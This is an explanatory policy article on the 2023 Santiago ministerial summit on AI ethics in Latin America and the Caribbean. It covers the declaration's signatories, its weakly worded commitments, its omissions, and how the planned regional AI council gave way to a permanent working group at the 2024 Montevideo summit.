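# The 2023 Santiago ministerial summit on AI ethics and the Santiago Declaration

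## What was the Santiago summit, and who took part?

The Santiago summit was a meeting of Latin American and Caribbean governments about the ethics of artificial intelligence (AI). It took place in the Chilean capital on 23 and 24 October 2023. The Chilean government organised it with UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, and CAF, the development bank of Latin America and the Caribbean. Twenty governments signed the Santiago Declaration at the summit and agreed to set up a working group to prepare an intergovernmental AI council for the region.

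The two-day summit included a forum and a meeting of ministers and senior officials. People from industry, academia, parliaments and civil society took part in the forum, and the public could register to follow it online or, while places lasted, in person at the foreign ministry. The delegations of ministers and officials were to negotiate the declaration on the Monday afternoon and sign it on the Tuesday at La Moneda, the presidential palace, according to a science ministry release that Mediabanco (2023) carried on the opening day.

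Inria Chile (2023), the Chilean centre of a French computing research institute, described one forum session, on Chile's own experience with AI. Its chief executive, Nayat Sánchez-Pi, told the panel that Chile urgently needed a personal data law. Rodrigo Durán of Chile's National Center for Artificial Intelligence (CENIA) was more cautious about regulation. He argued that public decision-makers who distrust a technology tend to regulate it, and that legislators did not yet fully understand what they were regulating. On the same day, the ministers signed a text agreeing to examine the need for new legal frameworks.

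The many governments at the summit (in Spanish, the Cumbre Ministerial y de Altas Autoridades de América Latina y el Caribe) agreed on the four-page *Declaración de Santiago* (2023) in one afternoon, so they almost certainly had a draft to work from. The declaration's second paragraph follows, almost phrase for phrase, a press release from two months earlier, *Artificial Intelligence Can Contribute to Transforming Development Models in Latin America* (2023). The press release came from ECLAC, the United Nations' economic commission for the region, which has its headquarters in Santiago.

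Several of these documents have similar names. In November 2024, a different ministerial conference in Santiago adopted ECLAC's *Santiago Declaration* (2024), which concerns the information society in general and is not part of the process that began in 2023. There are also two Montevideo declarations. More than 100 specialists signed one at Khipu, a Latin American AI conference, in March 2023, as Mediabanco (2023) reported. Two paragraphs of the 2023 Santiago Declaration draw on it. Ministers adopted the other, the *Montevideo Declaration* (2024), at their second summit in October 2024. Below, "Montevideo Declaration" refers to the ministers' text, and "March 2023 Montevideo Declaration" refers to the specialists' text.

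### The three organisers

Chile invited the participants, hosted the summit and chaired it. Its minister of science, technology, knowledge and innovation, Aisén Etcheverry, led the negotiations between the countries, as Radio Nuevo Mundo reported in *Chile liderará iniciativa de gobernanza de Inteligencia Artificial en América Latina* (2023). The foreign minister, Alberto van Klaveren, opened the summit.

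The science ministry based Chile's claim to lead on its 2021 national AI policy, among the first in the region, and its first place in the new Latin American Artificial Intelligence Index. The index was not entirely neutral, because CENIA, a Chilean centre, produced it, although ECLAC also lists CAF, the Inter-American Development Bank and the Organization of American States as supporters, with technical help from UNESCO and Stanford University. It covered only 12 countries.

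The ministry was later more critical of the 2021 policy. MinCiencia wrote in *Traspaso de Gobierno 2022-2026*, its report for the 2026 handover of government, that the policy had come without a legislative push or an institution to carry it out. Some severity is to be expected from a government describing what it inherited from its predecessor, but public services did in fact have no common official guidelines for using AI until 2024. Chile came to the summit with a strategy and research centres but few rules.

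UNESCO and CAF came to the summit with a plan for a regional council that they had announced 17 months earlier. In May 2022, Gabriela Ramos, who headed UNESCO's work on the social and human sciences, and Sergio Díaz-Granados, CAF's executive president, signed a letter of intent to apply UNESCO's ethical standard for AI in the region. Both organisations pledged to create a Regional AI Ethics Council, which CAF (2022) described as a body of national and local governments that would help its members with methods, guidelines and training. They made this pledge six months before the release of ChatGPT, the chatbot that led cabinets to take up AI.

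At the end of the declaration, the ministers recognised the "technical and financial support" that CAF and UNESCO provided in Santiago, without naming sums. UNESCO's particular contribution was the standard, while the ministers credited CAF with several years of work on the region's digital agenda, including help for countries that wanted a national AI policy.

### The UNESCO Recommendation and its two tools

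UNESCO's General Conference, the assembly of its member states, adopted the standard in Paris on 23 November 2021. UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) calls for states to apply its provisions "on a voluntary basis", through legislation or other steps that suit their constitutions. It sets no penalty for states that do not. UNESCO declined to fix a single definition of AI, because any definition would have to change with the technology. The standard covers systems that process data in a way that resembles intelligent behaviour, from first research to disassembly. It sets out values and principles, including human rights, fairness, privacy and human oversight, and then 11 areas of policy, including data, gender, education, labour and health.

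All 193 member states of the time adopted it. In Santiago, Ramos put the number at 194 because the United States had since rejoined UNESCO. Every government the organisers invited had therefore already accepted the principles, at least formally, so the delegations could start from a common vocabulary.

Such principles are hard to apply, so UNESCO built two instruments to help. The first, the *Readiness Assessment Methodology* (2023), is essentially a long questionnaire that examines a country in five dimensions: legal, social and cultural, economic, scientific and educational, and technological. If a country has a national AI strategy, for instance, the assessors ask whether it has a budget, an implementation plan and provisions for monitoring, and whether anyone has checked that it works. An independent consultant or research organisation does the assessment, supported by a national team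 from government, universities, civil society and business. The assessment ends with a country report and a plan of action. UNESCO insists that the purpose is not to rank countries.

In 2023, Chile became the first Latin American country to go through this exercise. MinCiencia held six workshops around the country and one online, with more than 300 participants, and used the findings to revise the national AI policy. Chile could therefore show the visiting delegations an example of what UNESCO was offering them.

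The second instrument, the ethical impact assessment, examines a single AI system. UNESCO's *Ethical Impact Assessment* (2023) is mainly for officials who buy such systems for the state. The officials first describe the system and its purpose, and ask whether AI is a proportionate answer to the problem. This stage rules out social scoring and mass surveillance. For each of UNESCO's principles, they then record what safeguards are in place and what good or harm the system may do. If they don't know enough to answer a question, they can send it to the companies bidding for the contract. UNESCO encourages governments to publish the completed form, but cannot make them do so.

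### Why the meeting took place in October 2023

The immediate reason was generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or sound on request. A month after taking office in 2023, Etcheverry called back the experts who had advised on the 2021 policy and added new ones. In a ministry release on Mediabanco, the minister said that uses such as ChatGPT made it necessary to review what Chile was doing. Etcheverry said that in less than three years attention had moved from developing the technology to its effects on society. The experts also discussed Chile's need to be present where international standards were being written.

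By mid-August, Carolina Gainza, the undersecretary of science, had announced the date of the forum at a university seminar. She gave a broader version of the same reason, that the region needed a voice in a global discussion and "cannot be left out", in the words of the Center for Mathematical Modeling's *Undersecretary of Science warns of “advances and dangers” of Artificial Intelligence*. She also promised that Chile would present an update of its AI policy at the forum. The ministry's work on that update continued into 2024.

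At the summit Ramos, too, spoke of the challenges of generative AI, especially inequality and bias. The forum's programme gave the subject less room than the speeches might suggest. In *Keynoting the first Forum on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a keynote speaker recalled being the only one to talk about it. Generative AI explains the meeting's urgency better than its agenda, which followed the broader UNESCO Recommendation, a text that predates ChatGPT.

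The other motive was the region's weak position in global rule-making. In the fourteenth paragraph of the declaration, the ministers warned that developing countries had been absent from or poorly represented in the bodies that govern technology worldwide, a point they took from the UN secretary-general's roadmap for digital cooperation. UNESCO had also noted in 2021 that poorer countries were underrepresented in the debate on AI ethics. At the summit, Ramos gave a more positive view, calling the region a relevant player in the world's conversation on AI before urging it to unify its voice.

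Minister Etcheverry told reporters that the UN was going to present a proposal on AI governance by December. If the region could come to that work "as a bloc, it would be historic", the minister said, because Latin America had not been part of such conversations before. Radio Nuevo Mundo quoted Díaz-Granados making a similar point, with the caution that the region's countries differ in digital maturity. On the opening day, Etcheverry also hoped that someone, "hopefully from Chile", could represent Latin America in the talks at the OECD, the UN and UNESCO.

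On 26 October, two days after the signing, UN secretary-general António Guterres launched an advisory body on AI, according to the United Nations' *Press Remarks Launching High-Level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The body was to give preliminary recommendations by the end of the year and final ones by the summer of 2024, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Launch of AI Advisory Body for international governance of artificial intelligence* (2023). Its interim report, which is probably the proposal Etcheverry had in mind, came out on 21 December. The report centred on seven functions for international AI governance, from scanning for risks to collaboration on data and computing capacity, according to the United Nations' *UN AI Advisory Body calls for grounding artificial intelligence in universal principles* (2023). The region had only eight weeks after the Santiago signing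 to influence this first draft, and its new working group was not due to meet until the first half of 2024, so the final recommendations were a more realistic target.

### Who signed, and how many came

The declaration carries no list of signatories. The names come from announcements made at the time, and InvestChile's *Chile leads regional initiative on ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2023) and Radio Nuevo Mundo give the same 20:

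- **South America:** Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Ecuador, Paraguay, Peru, Suriname, Uruguay and Venezuela.
- **Mexico and Central America:** Mexico, Costa Rica, El Salvador, Guatemala and Honduras.
- **The Caribbean:** Cuba, the Dominican Republic, Jamaica, Saint Lucia, and Saint Vincent and the Grenadines.

InvestChile is the government's investment agency, and both lists probably come from the science ministry, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Still, 20 is the only total for the signing that comes with a list of names. Some signatories were officials in charge of their country's digital or AI policy rather than ministers.

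Other sources give different counts. The ministry's opening-day release, published in Mediabanco, listed 18 countries as present, leaving Cuba and Ecuador out of the 20. Their delegations may have arrived late or joined only for the signing. The keynote speaker wrote of 23 countries, but counted people from companies, nonprofits and universities as well as officials, so that total could include countries whose governments sent no delegation.

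The figure of 24 is harder to explain. MinCiencia used it in the handover report, more than two years after the event, for the number of countries whose authorities took part. If it is right, four governments came to Santiago and left without signing, and the ministry did not name them. The ministry may also have counted officials who attended the forum but not the ministers' meeting. Inria Chile gave a higher figure, "more than 30 countries in the region". Latin America and the Caribbean has 33 sovereign states, so this would mean nearly all of them, and no other account gives a figure near that. Perhaps it includes people who had registered to watch online.

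Twenty of those 33 states signed, including all the largest economies, Brazil and Mexico among them. In South America, only Bolivia and Guyana did not sign, and in Central America, only Belize, Nicaragua and Panama did not. The share of signatories was lowest in the Caribbean, where eight of the 13 sovereign states did not sign, including Haiti, Trinidad and Tobago, Barbados and the Bahamas. Bolivia and Haiti, with roughly 12 million people each, are the most populous non-signatories. Bolivia and Panama were also the only two of the 12 countries in the Latin American index that did not sign.

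The Chilean announcements gave no reasons for these absences, and a missing signature does not necessarily mean that a government refused to sign. Panama and Guyana sent representatives to a ministerial meeting on AI in Cartagena, Colombia, in August 2024. The governments there stressed the importance of the process that had begun in Santiago, in a joint text published by Colombia's ministry for information technology (MinTIC, 2024).

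## What does the Santiago Declaration commit its signatories to?

The Santiago Declaration contains very few concrete commitments. Each of the 20 signatory governments promised to name a contact official for the new working group, and together they agreed to begin studying whether they needed new laws on AI. Most of the rest lists matters the ministers considered important. The declaration is a political text with no legal force, and it has no clause on ratification or entry into force. The ministers set no deadline for national laws, provided no budget and assigned nobody to check what governments did afterwards.

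The four-page Santiago Declaration has three parts. In 14 opening paragraphs, the ministers set out what they believe about AI, human rights and the region's place in the world. Eleven numbered proclamations follow, which contain most of the policy. The last part lists six decisions, of which two are thanks to the organisers and four concern regional dialogue and the working group.

The Santiago Declaration did not change existing law. Its first paragraph reaffirms human rights law, which already bound the signatories. Its eleventh covers due diligence, meaning that companies and others look for the harm their AI may do and then prevent or repair it. The declaration calls this a minimum ethical framework, to be applied in line with each country's own legislation, so a company in a country without such legislation gained no new duty.

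### The eleven proclamations

In the first proclamation, the ministers declared that states must anticipate AI's opportunities and risks by designing policies and strategies and establishing effective national institutions. They added that countries "will take into account" the principles of the UNESCO Recommendation and its two tools, the readiness assessment and the ethical impact assessment, and would promote other groups' participation in policymaking. This wording does not require governments to use the tools. A government could study UNESCO's questionnaire, decide not to complete it and still meet this commitment.

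In the second proclamation, on new law, the signatories "agree to begin an analysis" of the need for new legal frameworks and regulatory agendas, but they do not agree to legislate. A government would comply in full even if it concluded that its data protection and consumer laws were enough. It would also comply if it never finished the analysis, because the ministers set no date for completing or publishing it. The ministers used stronger language in the opening paragraphs, where they underlined the demand to draw up and adopt legal rules.

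The ministers did indicate that the analysis should weigh both *ex ante* regulation, meaning rules that apply before a system causes harm, and a regional ecosystem for innovation. The Spanish is rough here because the ministers call for a balance "between" the need to control risks, then start a new sentence about promoting innovation. The meaning can still be worked out, but they gave no guidance on which side should prevail when a rule would protect people and slow a local company down.

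On education, the ministers thought it fundamental to build skills and to help most of the population understand how AI will affect their lives. They also wanted teachers to have emotional as well as technical skills, so that students contribute to technology as well as consume it. In the fourth proclamation, a single sentence on inclusion and gender, the ministers said that countries should promote inclusive AI and gender equity, and narrow gaps with attention to how disadvantages linked to factors such as sex, race and poverty combine.

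The passage on workers is heavily hedged. The ministers called monitoring AI's effect on workers a "priority" but did not say who should do it. They also saw a need "to think about" forms of protection and intervention, in case these prove justified. They worried about unemployment and exclusion, especially among the young.

The ministers also wanted more investment, incentives for innovative uses of AI, and the conditions for home-grown ("endogenous") solutions. They said countries should produce better evidence on AI's effects on society, with figures broken down by group. In the same proclamation on evidence, they called for transparency in AI operations and responsibility for their impact.

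In the eighth proclamation, the ministers state that countries may "benefit from coordinated positions", with a view to autonomy and independence in their decisions. No government has to consult its neighbours before taking its own position. This is weaker than the main aim Etcheverry gave the press on the summit's first day, which, according to Mediabanco, was a body that would give the region "a common voice" on AI. InvestChile later described the declaration as an effort to find such a voice.

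The last two proclamations are about resources. The ministers found it "positive" to improve the governance, quality and representativeness of the data that developers use to train AI systems, and to invest in safe and fair ways of exchanging data. They found it "advisable" to promote sharing infrastructure and computing power. The wording is mild, probably because shared data centres cost money and need a host.

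### Grading the promises by their verbs

Arranged from firmest to softest, the commitments look like this:

| Wording | Where it stands | What a signatory takes on |
|---|---|---|
| "commit" (*comprometen*) | Closing decisions | Naming a contact official |
| "agree" (*acuerdan*) | Proclamation 2 | Beginning an analysis of the need for new law |
| "will take into account", "will promote" | Proclamation 1 | Considering UNESCO's principles and tools; involving other groups |
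| "should" or an equivalent | Proclamations 4 and 7 | Encouraging inclusive AI; producing evidence |
| "fundamental", "priority", "indispensable" | Proclamations 3, 5, 6 and 9 | A shared view that skills, workers, investment and innovation matter |
| "positive", "advisable" | Proclamations 10 and 11 | A shared view that better data and shared computing would help |
| "may benefit" | Proclamation 8 | A hope for coordinated positions |

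The verb *comprometer* appears only one other time, in the passage on teachers, where it means to engage students. The ministers also approved the working group and elected Chile to lead it, and both decisions took effect when they signed. Their language is therefore firmer on arranging further meetings than on AI itself. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) describes the Santiago and Montevideo declarations as encouraging regional coordination and high-level dialogue, which is about right.

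Press coverage made some of the declaration's wording stronger. Radio Nuevo Mundo reported that, under the declaration, human oversight and decision must be maintained "always", a word that does not appear in the text. The ministers named human oversight twice, each time as one principle in a long list, and attached no rule to it.

UNESCO's *Recomendación sobre la ética de la inteligencia artificial* (2022), the Spanish version of the Recommendation, was more precise, but it did not demand constant oversight either. It allows people to hand control to an AI system in limited contexts for the sake of efficiency. They remain responsible for the result, and as a rule they should not leave life-and-death decisions to a machine. Ethical and legal responsibility must always be traceable to a person or an existing legal entity. The reporter's "always" may have come from this requirement.

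### What the ministers borrowed

The declaration has eight footnotes, all in the opening paragraphs, which name the texts that passages draw on. Three sources appear twice: the UNESCO Recommendation, the March 2023 Montevideo Declaration, and a 2019 UN Human Rights Council resolution on privacy in the digital age. The ministers took the idea that people have the same rights online as offline from the Council. The other notes cite the UN's 2030 development agenda, another Council resolution, and the secretary-general's roadmap for digital cooperation. The ministers also drew on ECLAC's press release, but no footnote cites ECLAC.

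The declaration adopts all ten of UNESCO's principles, as *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) notes. The ministers listed 13 principles in the ninth paragraph, adding gender equality, accessibility and information security to UNESCO's ten. In the second proclamation they listed 14, dropping information security, adding inclusion and cultural diversity, and changing "gender equality" to "gender diversity". Delegations may have negotiated these changes, or the differences may have been an oversight.

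The Santiago Declaration's most distinctly regional claim, in its second paragraph, is that there is an urgent need to build the region's cultures into AI made "for and with" its people. The ministers wanted the region to take part in research and development, not merely supply raw data and cheap manual annotation (labelling images, text or sound so that a system can learn from them). A country that supplies only the data and labels gets little of the finished product's value.

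This sentence comes almost word for word from the Montevideo Declaration, a March 2023 statement by specialists. Fundación Vía Libre (2023), where one of the signatories worked, published the declaration in full. The ministers widened its reference to Latin Americans to cover the people of the whole region, including the Caribbean, and added that AI's creators should consider national and regional priorities and capacities.

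The worry has lasted, and the UN's development programme (UNDP, 2026) warned of new forms of "digital extractivism" in a report on a meeting it convened with CAF. It blamed low computing capacity and the processing of data outside the region, and said the remedy was stronger infrastructure, skills and data governance. The ministers had touched on all three in Santiago, but they had described measures on data and computing only as "positive" and "advisable".

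The ministers also left out some of the specialists' firmer ideas. The specialists had wanted to strengthen the "sovereignty" of Latin American countries over AI strategy and regulation, but the ministers wrote of autonomy and independence in decision-making. The Santiago Declaration also omits the specialists' proposed criteria for classifying AI technologies by risk and their proposed instruments for suspending those with unacceptable risks.

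### What the ministers left out

The Santiago ministers named risks to work, privacy, democracy and equality, but did not rank them or attach different duties to them. By contrast, the European Union's AI Act, the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) guide and the African Union's AI strategy all sort risks into categories, as Okolo and Raji pointed out. In the ASEAN guide, for example, a minimal-risk system can run with very little human oversight, while a high-risk one needs human control at all times.

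The Santiago Declaration does not prohibit any uses of AI. UNESCO had written under its principle of proportionality that nobody should use AI for social scoring or mass surveillance. The declaration adopts the principle's name but omits both prohibitions. It also does not mention facial recognition, though Fundación Vía Libre had described its use in public spaces in several of the region's cities as a risk to the population.

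The declaration also doesn't mention generative AI, even though it had given the summit much of its urgency. The general wording covers it, since the ministers wanted a rights perspective throughout AI's life cycle. But they did not address the problems that had made generative AI a political issue, such as disinformation and authors' rights. A text that names no particular technology stays relevant longer but gives officials less help with current systems.

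The Santiago Declaration does not mention weapons or other military uses. Its nearest phrase is a hope for "peaceful coexistence with technologies". Nine months later, legislators from the region addressed weapons directly in Parlatino's *Declaración sobre Inteligencia Artificial* (2024), the text of a conference at the Latin American and Caribbean Parliament in Panama. They called autonomous weapons a serious danger to peace and security. They also wanted an international convention on AI and, much as the specialists had proposed, rules for suspending systems with unacceptable dangers. This was easier for them to write because they did not run the ministries that would have to carry it out.

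Like many other AI texts, the Santiago Declaration does not cover military use. The EU's AI Act does not cover it either, according to *Gobernanza global de la IA* (González Mama, Pérez Aledda and Palacios, 2025), a survey of AI rules from a free-expression research centre in Buenos Aires. Critics of the UN General Assembly's first AI resolution, from March 2024, complained of the same gap.

The declaration does not mention severe risks from highly capable systems, such as large-scale cyberattacks or a loss of human control. The closest passage is the tenth paragraph, where the ministers accepted that many scenarios are "still unthought of" and that states should prepare for them with the best available evidence. This wording could cover severe risks, but it does not assign responsibility for them to anyone. The EU, by comparison, requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic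 risk" to test them and report incidents.

Some writers have read more into the declaration than it contains. Okolo and Raji credit it with emphasising the preservation of Indigenous knowledge, but the ministers mentioned Indigenous peoples only once, among the groups who would gain from access to information technology. Muñoz (2024), in *Inteligencia artificial*, attributes a principle of regulatory harmonisation across the region to the Santiago and Montevideo declarations, but the ministers in Santiago went no further than coordination.

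### The argument over a soft text

Víctor Muñoz, a former chief information officer of Colombia's government, also reported figures that help to explain why the text is so broad. By his account, the Latin American AI index sorted 19 countries in 2024. It classed three of the Santiago signatories as "pioneers" (Chile, Brazil and Uruguay), seven as "adopters" and seven, including Guatemala, Honduras and Cuba, as only "explorers". The other three signatories, all small Caribbean states, were not on his list. Saint Lucia could easily have been unable to meet a binding duty that suited Brazil.

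IAPP's *AI regulation in Latin America*, a commentary from an association of privacy professionals, defends a gradual approach on similar grounds. The EU wrote its AI rules with strong institutions and long experience of digital regulation, and Latin American countries may not be able to copy those rules. The commentary recommends that they build skills, infrastructure and competent public bodies before or while they write detailed rules. It welcomes the Santiago Declaration as part of an effort to develop frameworks that fit the region, but asks for a strong commitment to human rights so that regional activity does not lend legitimacy to authoritarian national rules. This is a real concern because Cuba and Venezuela signed the Declaration alongside Chile and Uruguay.

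Even a general text may be useful to a country with no AI law. *EU Digital Regulation and Guatemala* (2025) makes this point about Guatemala, where the declaration offers policymakers guiding principles. Okolo and Raji see a further benefit for smaller states, which can pool expertise with their neighbours and avoid duplicating work. Binding agreements are also slow. Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay took part in negotiating the Council of Europe's AI treaty, but none had signed it by July 2025.

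The declaration's defenders also value it as a beginning. In the Montevideo Declaration, the ministers wrote that their first text had laid the foundations for building ethical AI with a regional focus. They were judging their own work, but Globethics (2026), an ethics organisation, also counts the summit declarations as part of "a solid foundation" in a regional position paper. Globethics collected contributions from 30 civil society organisations and academic institutions in ten countries, partly at a meeting during the third summit.

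Muñoz, who favours gradual approaches, was blunter about the results. He wrote that the region's initiatives are mainly declaratory and non-binding, and that it lacks specialised bodies to supervise AI and enforce the rules. The lack of such bodies complicates any case for a stricter declaration. Argentina, Brazil and Chile have bills that classify AI systems by risk, but Muñoz doubted that the region had the technical staff and money to carry out the assessments, and a stricter declaration would not have provided those resources.

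Other critics have faulted similar texts from the Organization of American States (OAS). González Mama and colleagues criticized an OAS draft declaration for calling on states to collaborate without a concrete and complete roadmap. NODAL's *Organizaciones sociales presentan recomendaciones sobre tecnologia y derechos humanos* (2025) reported that the digital rights group Derechos Digitales urged governments not to leave their OAS commitments as "mere declarations of intent". Both complaints also fit Santiago's proclamations well, although neither was written about them.

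The Santiago Declaration is voluntary, like the OECD's AI principles. González Mama and colleagues objected to the OECD's principles because voluntary principles can make protecting human rights look optional, when states are already legally bound to protect them. The Santiago ministers partly avoided this problem by beginning with international human rights law, but they came closer to it when they described companies' due diligence as an ethical minimum.

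A related complaint is about who writes the rules. Derechos Digitales (2025) argued that debates on AI regulation move fast, on timetables that are not always clear, and have generally not done enough to include civil society or Latin American countries. The Santiago Declaration partly answers this complaint, because countries in the region wrote it. Civil society did not negotiate the text, although the ministers borrowed from the specialists' declaration.

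Differences between governments explain why the declaration is not binding, but they are a weaker excuse for its vagueness. ASEAN's members also differ widely in wealth and readiness, yet their guide, published four months after the Santiago summit, contains case studies and templates for assessing risk. In March 2024 the UN General Assembly agreed without a vote that states should refrain from using, or stop using, AI systems that cannot operate in line with human rights. All the Santiago signatories belong to the Assembly, so within five months of the summit they had accepted a clearer rule than they had written for themselves. Setting a date in Santiago for finishing the legal analysis, or promising to publish it, would have required little of even the least prepared government.

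## What became of the working group and the planned council up to Montevideo?

At their second summit, in Montevideo in October 2024, the ministers made the working group a permanent forum, passed the chair from Chile to Uruguay and approved a list of 11 products for the coming year. They did not mention the intergovernmental council that the group was meant to prepare, and neither their declaration nor Chile's later account of the process gives a reason.

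### The mandate and the origin of the council

Three paragraphs at the end of the Santiago Declaration set out the working group's mandate. The ministers approved the group "with a view to" forming an intergovernmental AI council, within the framework of the UNESCO Recommendation, to strengthen the region's capacities. They elected Chile to lead the group and asked it to call a working meeting in the first half of 2024. To make this easier, each government promised to name a contact official, or "focal point". The ministers also agreed to consider asking UNESCO and CAF to support the group for two years.

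They did not decide which governments would belong to the council, what it could decide, where it would sit or who would pay for it, and they set no date for its creation. The phrase "with a view to" is also looser than a promise, so a government could send an official to the working group for years without being obliged to create a council.

The idea for the council came from UNESCO and CAF. CAF described their 2022 plan as a council of local and national governments, but in Santiago the ministers called it "intergovernmental" and did not mention local authorities.

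Expectations for the council had grown by the summit's opening day, when La Región Hoy, a Chilean news site, listed it with the forum and the summit as permanent spaces for "exchange and decision-making" and described it as a body that "will be created as a consequence". The 2022 plan was for a service to governments rather than a place where they would make decisions together. The purpose the ministers wrote down, strengthening capacities, was closer to that more modest plan.

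### Chile's year in the chair

It is unclear whether Chile ever called the meeting planned for the first half of 2024. MinCiencia's year-by-year history of the group in the 2026 handover report does not mention one, and no other account of it has been found. The contact officials may still have met, perhaps online and without an announcement. They were certainly at work by August, because ministers from the region referred that month to a roadmap in preparation, and the finished roadmap credits the contact officials with choosing its first actions.

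In the same report, MinCiencia described the Santiago mandate as one to create a "permanent" regional space for coordination. The ministers had not called the group permanent in Santiago. They made it permanent a year later in Montevideo, so the ministry was describing the earlier mandate in terms of the later decision.

### A second AI group with the same coordinators

A different regional AI group did leave a record of a meeting in that period. On 13 March 2024, officials held a preparatory meeting for the AI working group of eLAC, the digital agenda that Latin American and Caribbean governments share. The slides are ECLAC's (CEPAL in Spanish) *Reunión Preparatoria Grupo de trabajo sobre Inteligencia Artificial* (2024). Chile's science ministry, the Chilean AI centre CENIA and AGESIC, Uruguay's agency for electronic government, coordinated the group, with ECLAC as technical secretariat.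 Chile was therefore running two regional AI groups at once, and Uruguay, its partner in the eLAC group, would take over the Santiago group that October.

The eLAC group was narrower and temporary. It was a forum for technical debate on how to design AI policy, and its term ended with the next ministerial conference on the digital agenda, then expected in November 2024. It had four tasks:

- to refine the Latin American AI index for its 2024 edition and add more countries;
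- to map the uses of AI in national and local government;
- to write an instrument for checking the minimum conditions for using AI in the public sector;
- to hold workshops and exchanges, in coordination with other bodies and especially on applying UNESCO's ethical principles.

In November 2023, a month after the Santiago summit, participants at a conference of the EU–Latin America and Caribbean Digital Alliance agreed to continue technical discussions on AI. According to CEPAL, Chile, Brazil and Uruguay were to lead them for the region, and Spain and Slovenia for the EU. These talks soon overlapped with eLAC's work. In a later presentation, CEPAL listed Spain and Slovenia as supporters of the eLAC group and announced a study trip to both countries for the region's policymakers.

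Some duplication was likely because ECLAC's planned instrument for the public sector was similar to UNESCO's ethical impact assessment, and the index overlapped with UNESCO's readiness assessment. The same few officials sat in both groups, which probably helped them avoid repeating work but also meant more meetings for ministries that had few AI specialists.

### The Cartagena summit

Colombia then called a ministerial AI summit in Cartagena on 8 and 9 August 2024, less than two months before the one in Montevideo. The *Declaración de Cartagena de Indias* (2024) names 17 participating countries, 14 of which had signed in Santiago. The other three were Guyana, Panama and Curaçao, a self-governing island within the Kingdom of the Netherlands. Mexico, Jamaica, El Salvador, Venezuela, Saint Lucia, and Saint Vincent and the Grenadines had signed in Santiago but were not on the Cartagena list.

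The governments in Cartagena concentrated on education, governance and what they called AI ecosystems, meaning the skills, computing power and research a country needs to build and use AI. They were also preparing for the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on digital cooperation due for adoption that September. They went further than the Santiago text, in which countries "may benefit" from coordination, by undertaking to promote dialogue aimed at agreeing common positions for international forums. They also promised to exchange good practice on developing general-purpose AI models in Spanish and Portuguese.

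Cuba entered a reservation to the paragraph that thanked international organisations, because some of them did not represent every country in the region. Cuba did not name them, but the paragraph included the Organization of American States and the Inter-American Development Bank, neither of which Cuba takes part in.

A second ministerial summit on AI within ten months could look like duplication. The governments wrote that they should create synergies with eLAC and not duplicate efforts, and that the region's work would come together in Montevideo, but they did not say which group should do what. In their two passages on the process that began in Santiago, they mentioned the first summit, the working group, the roadmap and the coming summit, but not the council.

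### What the ministers decided in Montevideo

AGESIC, UNESCO and CAF organised the second summit on 3 and 4 October 2024. Companies had a large part in it. The programme, CAF's *Second Ministerial Summit on Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), lists speakers from Microsoft, Nvidia, Telefónica and OpenAI, among others. The governments spent the second morning on their own business. They had an hour and three-quarters to present their progress and priorities, 40 minutes for the roadmap, and 15 minutes to approve the declaration and agree on the next venue. Officials had evidently settled the texts beforehand, and the roadmap is dated 2 October, the day before the summit opened.

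The English text, the *Declaration of Montevideo* (2024), changed the arrangements made in Santiago in several ways:

| Matter | Santiago, October 2023 | Montevideo, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the working group | Preparing a council | Permanent dialogue; coordinating the roadmap |
| Intergovernmental council | Planned, without a date | No mention |
| Chair | Chile | Uruguay |
| UNESCO and CAF | Ministers to consider asking for two years of support | Technical secretariat, with no end date |
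| Further summits | None scheduled | Every year |
| Work programme | One meeting in the first half of 2024 | 11 products, most within 12 months |

The group had existed for a year without written rules when the ministers, meeting in Montevideo, told it to draft its own terms of reference. They left the procedural questions to Uruguay and set no term for the chair, which Uruguay still held in June 2026, according to Presidencia de Uruguay. Earlier that year, MinCiencia still saw the next summit as a chance to consolidate the group "definitively" as a permanent body.

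UNESCO and CAF, which had proposed the council in 2022, became the technical secretariat of the group that was to prepare it, a firmer role than the Santiago ministers had foreseen. They offered to continue supporting the group in this role and to provide technical and financial help with the roadmap. The ministers thanked them for the offer but did not record an amount.

The Montevideo ministers also put more emphasis on each country's power to set AI policy according to its own interests and priorities, while recognising that regional governance mattered. They described the roadmap as a way to strengthen the region's "digital sovereignty", although they had avoided the word "sovereignty" in Santiago. They expressed interest in having every country in the region complete UNESCO's readiness assessment, so that the results would form a regional diagnosis.

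The ministers addressed duplication by naming both eLAC and Red Gealc, a network of the region's e-government agencies, and asking for coordination and convergence "where appropriate". They did not merge the groups or divide the work between them.

### What happened to the council

The ministers gave the working group a different purpose, but they passed no decision against the council, and nothing in the Montevideo Declaration revokes the Santiago mandate. The roadmap and MinCiencia's history of the process do not mention the council, and the history describes the Santiago decision only as the creation of the working group. None of these texts explains the change, so the ministers' reasons are unknown.

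Much of the work intended for the council survived in the roadmap. In 2022, UNESCO and CAF had wanted the council to give governments methods, guidelines and training. The roadmap includes a method for drafting regulation, guidance on gender and on data, and a series of workshops for decision-makers. A government that mainly wanted practical help could get much the same from the permanent group with its secretariat.

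The political side of the idea fared worse. A council of governments could have negotiated a common position and sent someone to defend it at the UN, close to what Minister Etcheverry had hoped for on the first day in Santiago. The Montevideo ministers described the working group as a space for dialogue and gave neither it nor its chair authority to speak for the region. The annual summit brings ministers together, but its assigned task is to discuss regional AI policy and follow up on the roadmap.

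### Who took part in Montevideo

The Montevideo Declaration, like the Santiago one, has no list of signatories, and the available counts differ. *The OECD.AI Policy Navigator*, a policy database, lists 15 countries: Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Cuba, Curaçao, the Dominican Republic, Ecuador, El Salvador, Honduras, Jamaica, Mexico, Panama, Paraguay, Peru and Uruguay. Dominican Today's *Dominican Republic to host third AI Ethics Ministerial Summit* (2024) reported that the 20 countries present had unanimously chosen the Dominican Republic as the next host. Telefónica's *2nd UNESCO Ministerial Summit*, a participating company's account, gives the figure as "more than 20".

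The OECD's list may be incomplete, since it begins with "Countries include". The programme also named speakers from two governments that are not on the list: Argentina's undersecretary for information technologies, on a panel about the readiness assessment, and an official from Guyana's education ministry. They may not have attended, and a delegation that did attend may not have endorsed the text. If both attended, the total would be 17, three fewer than the press figure.

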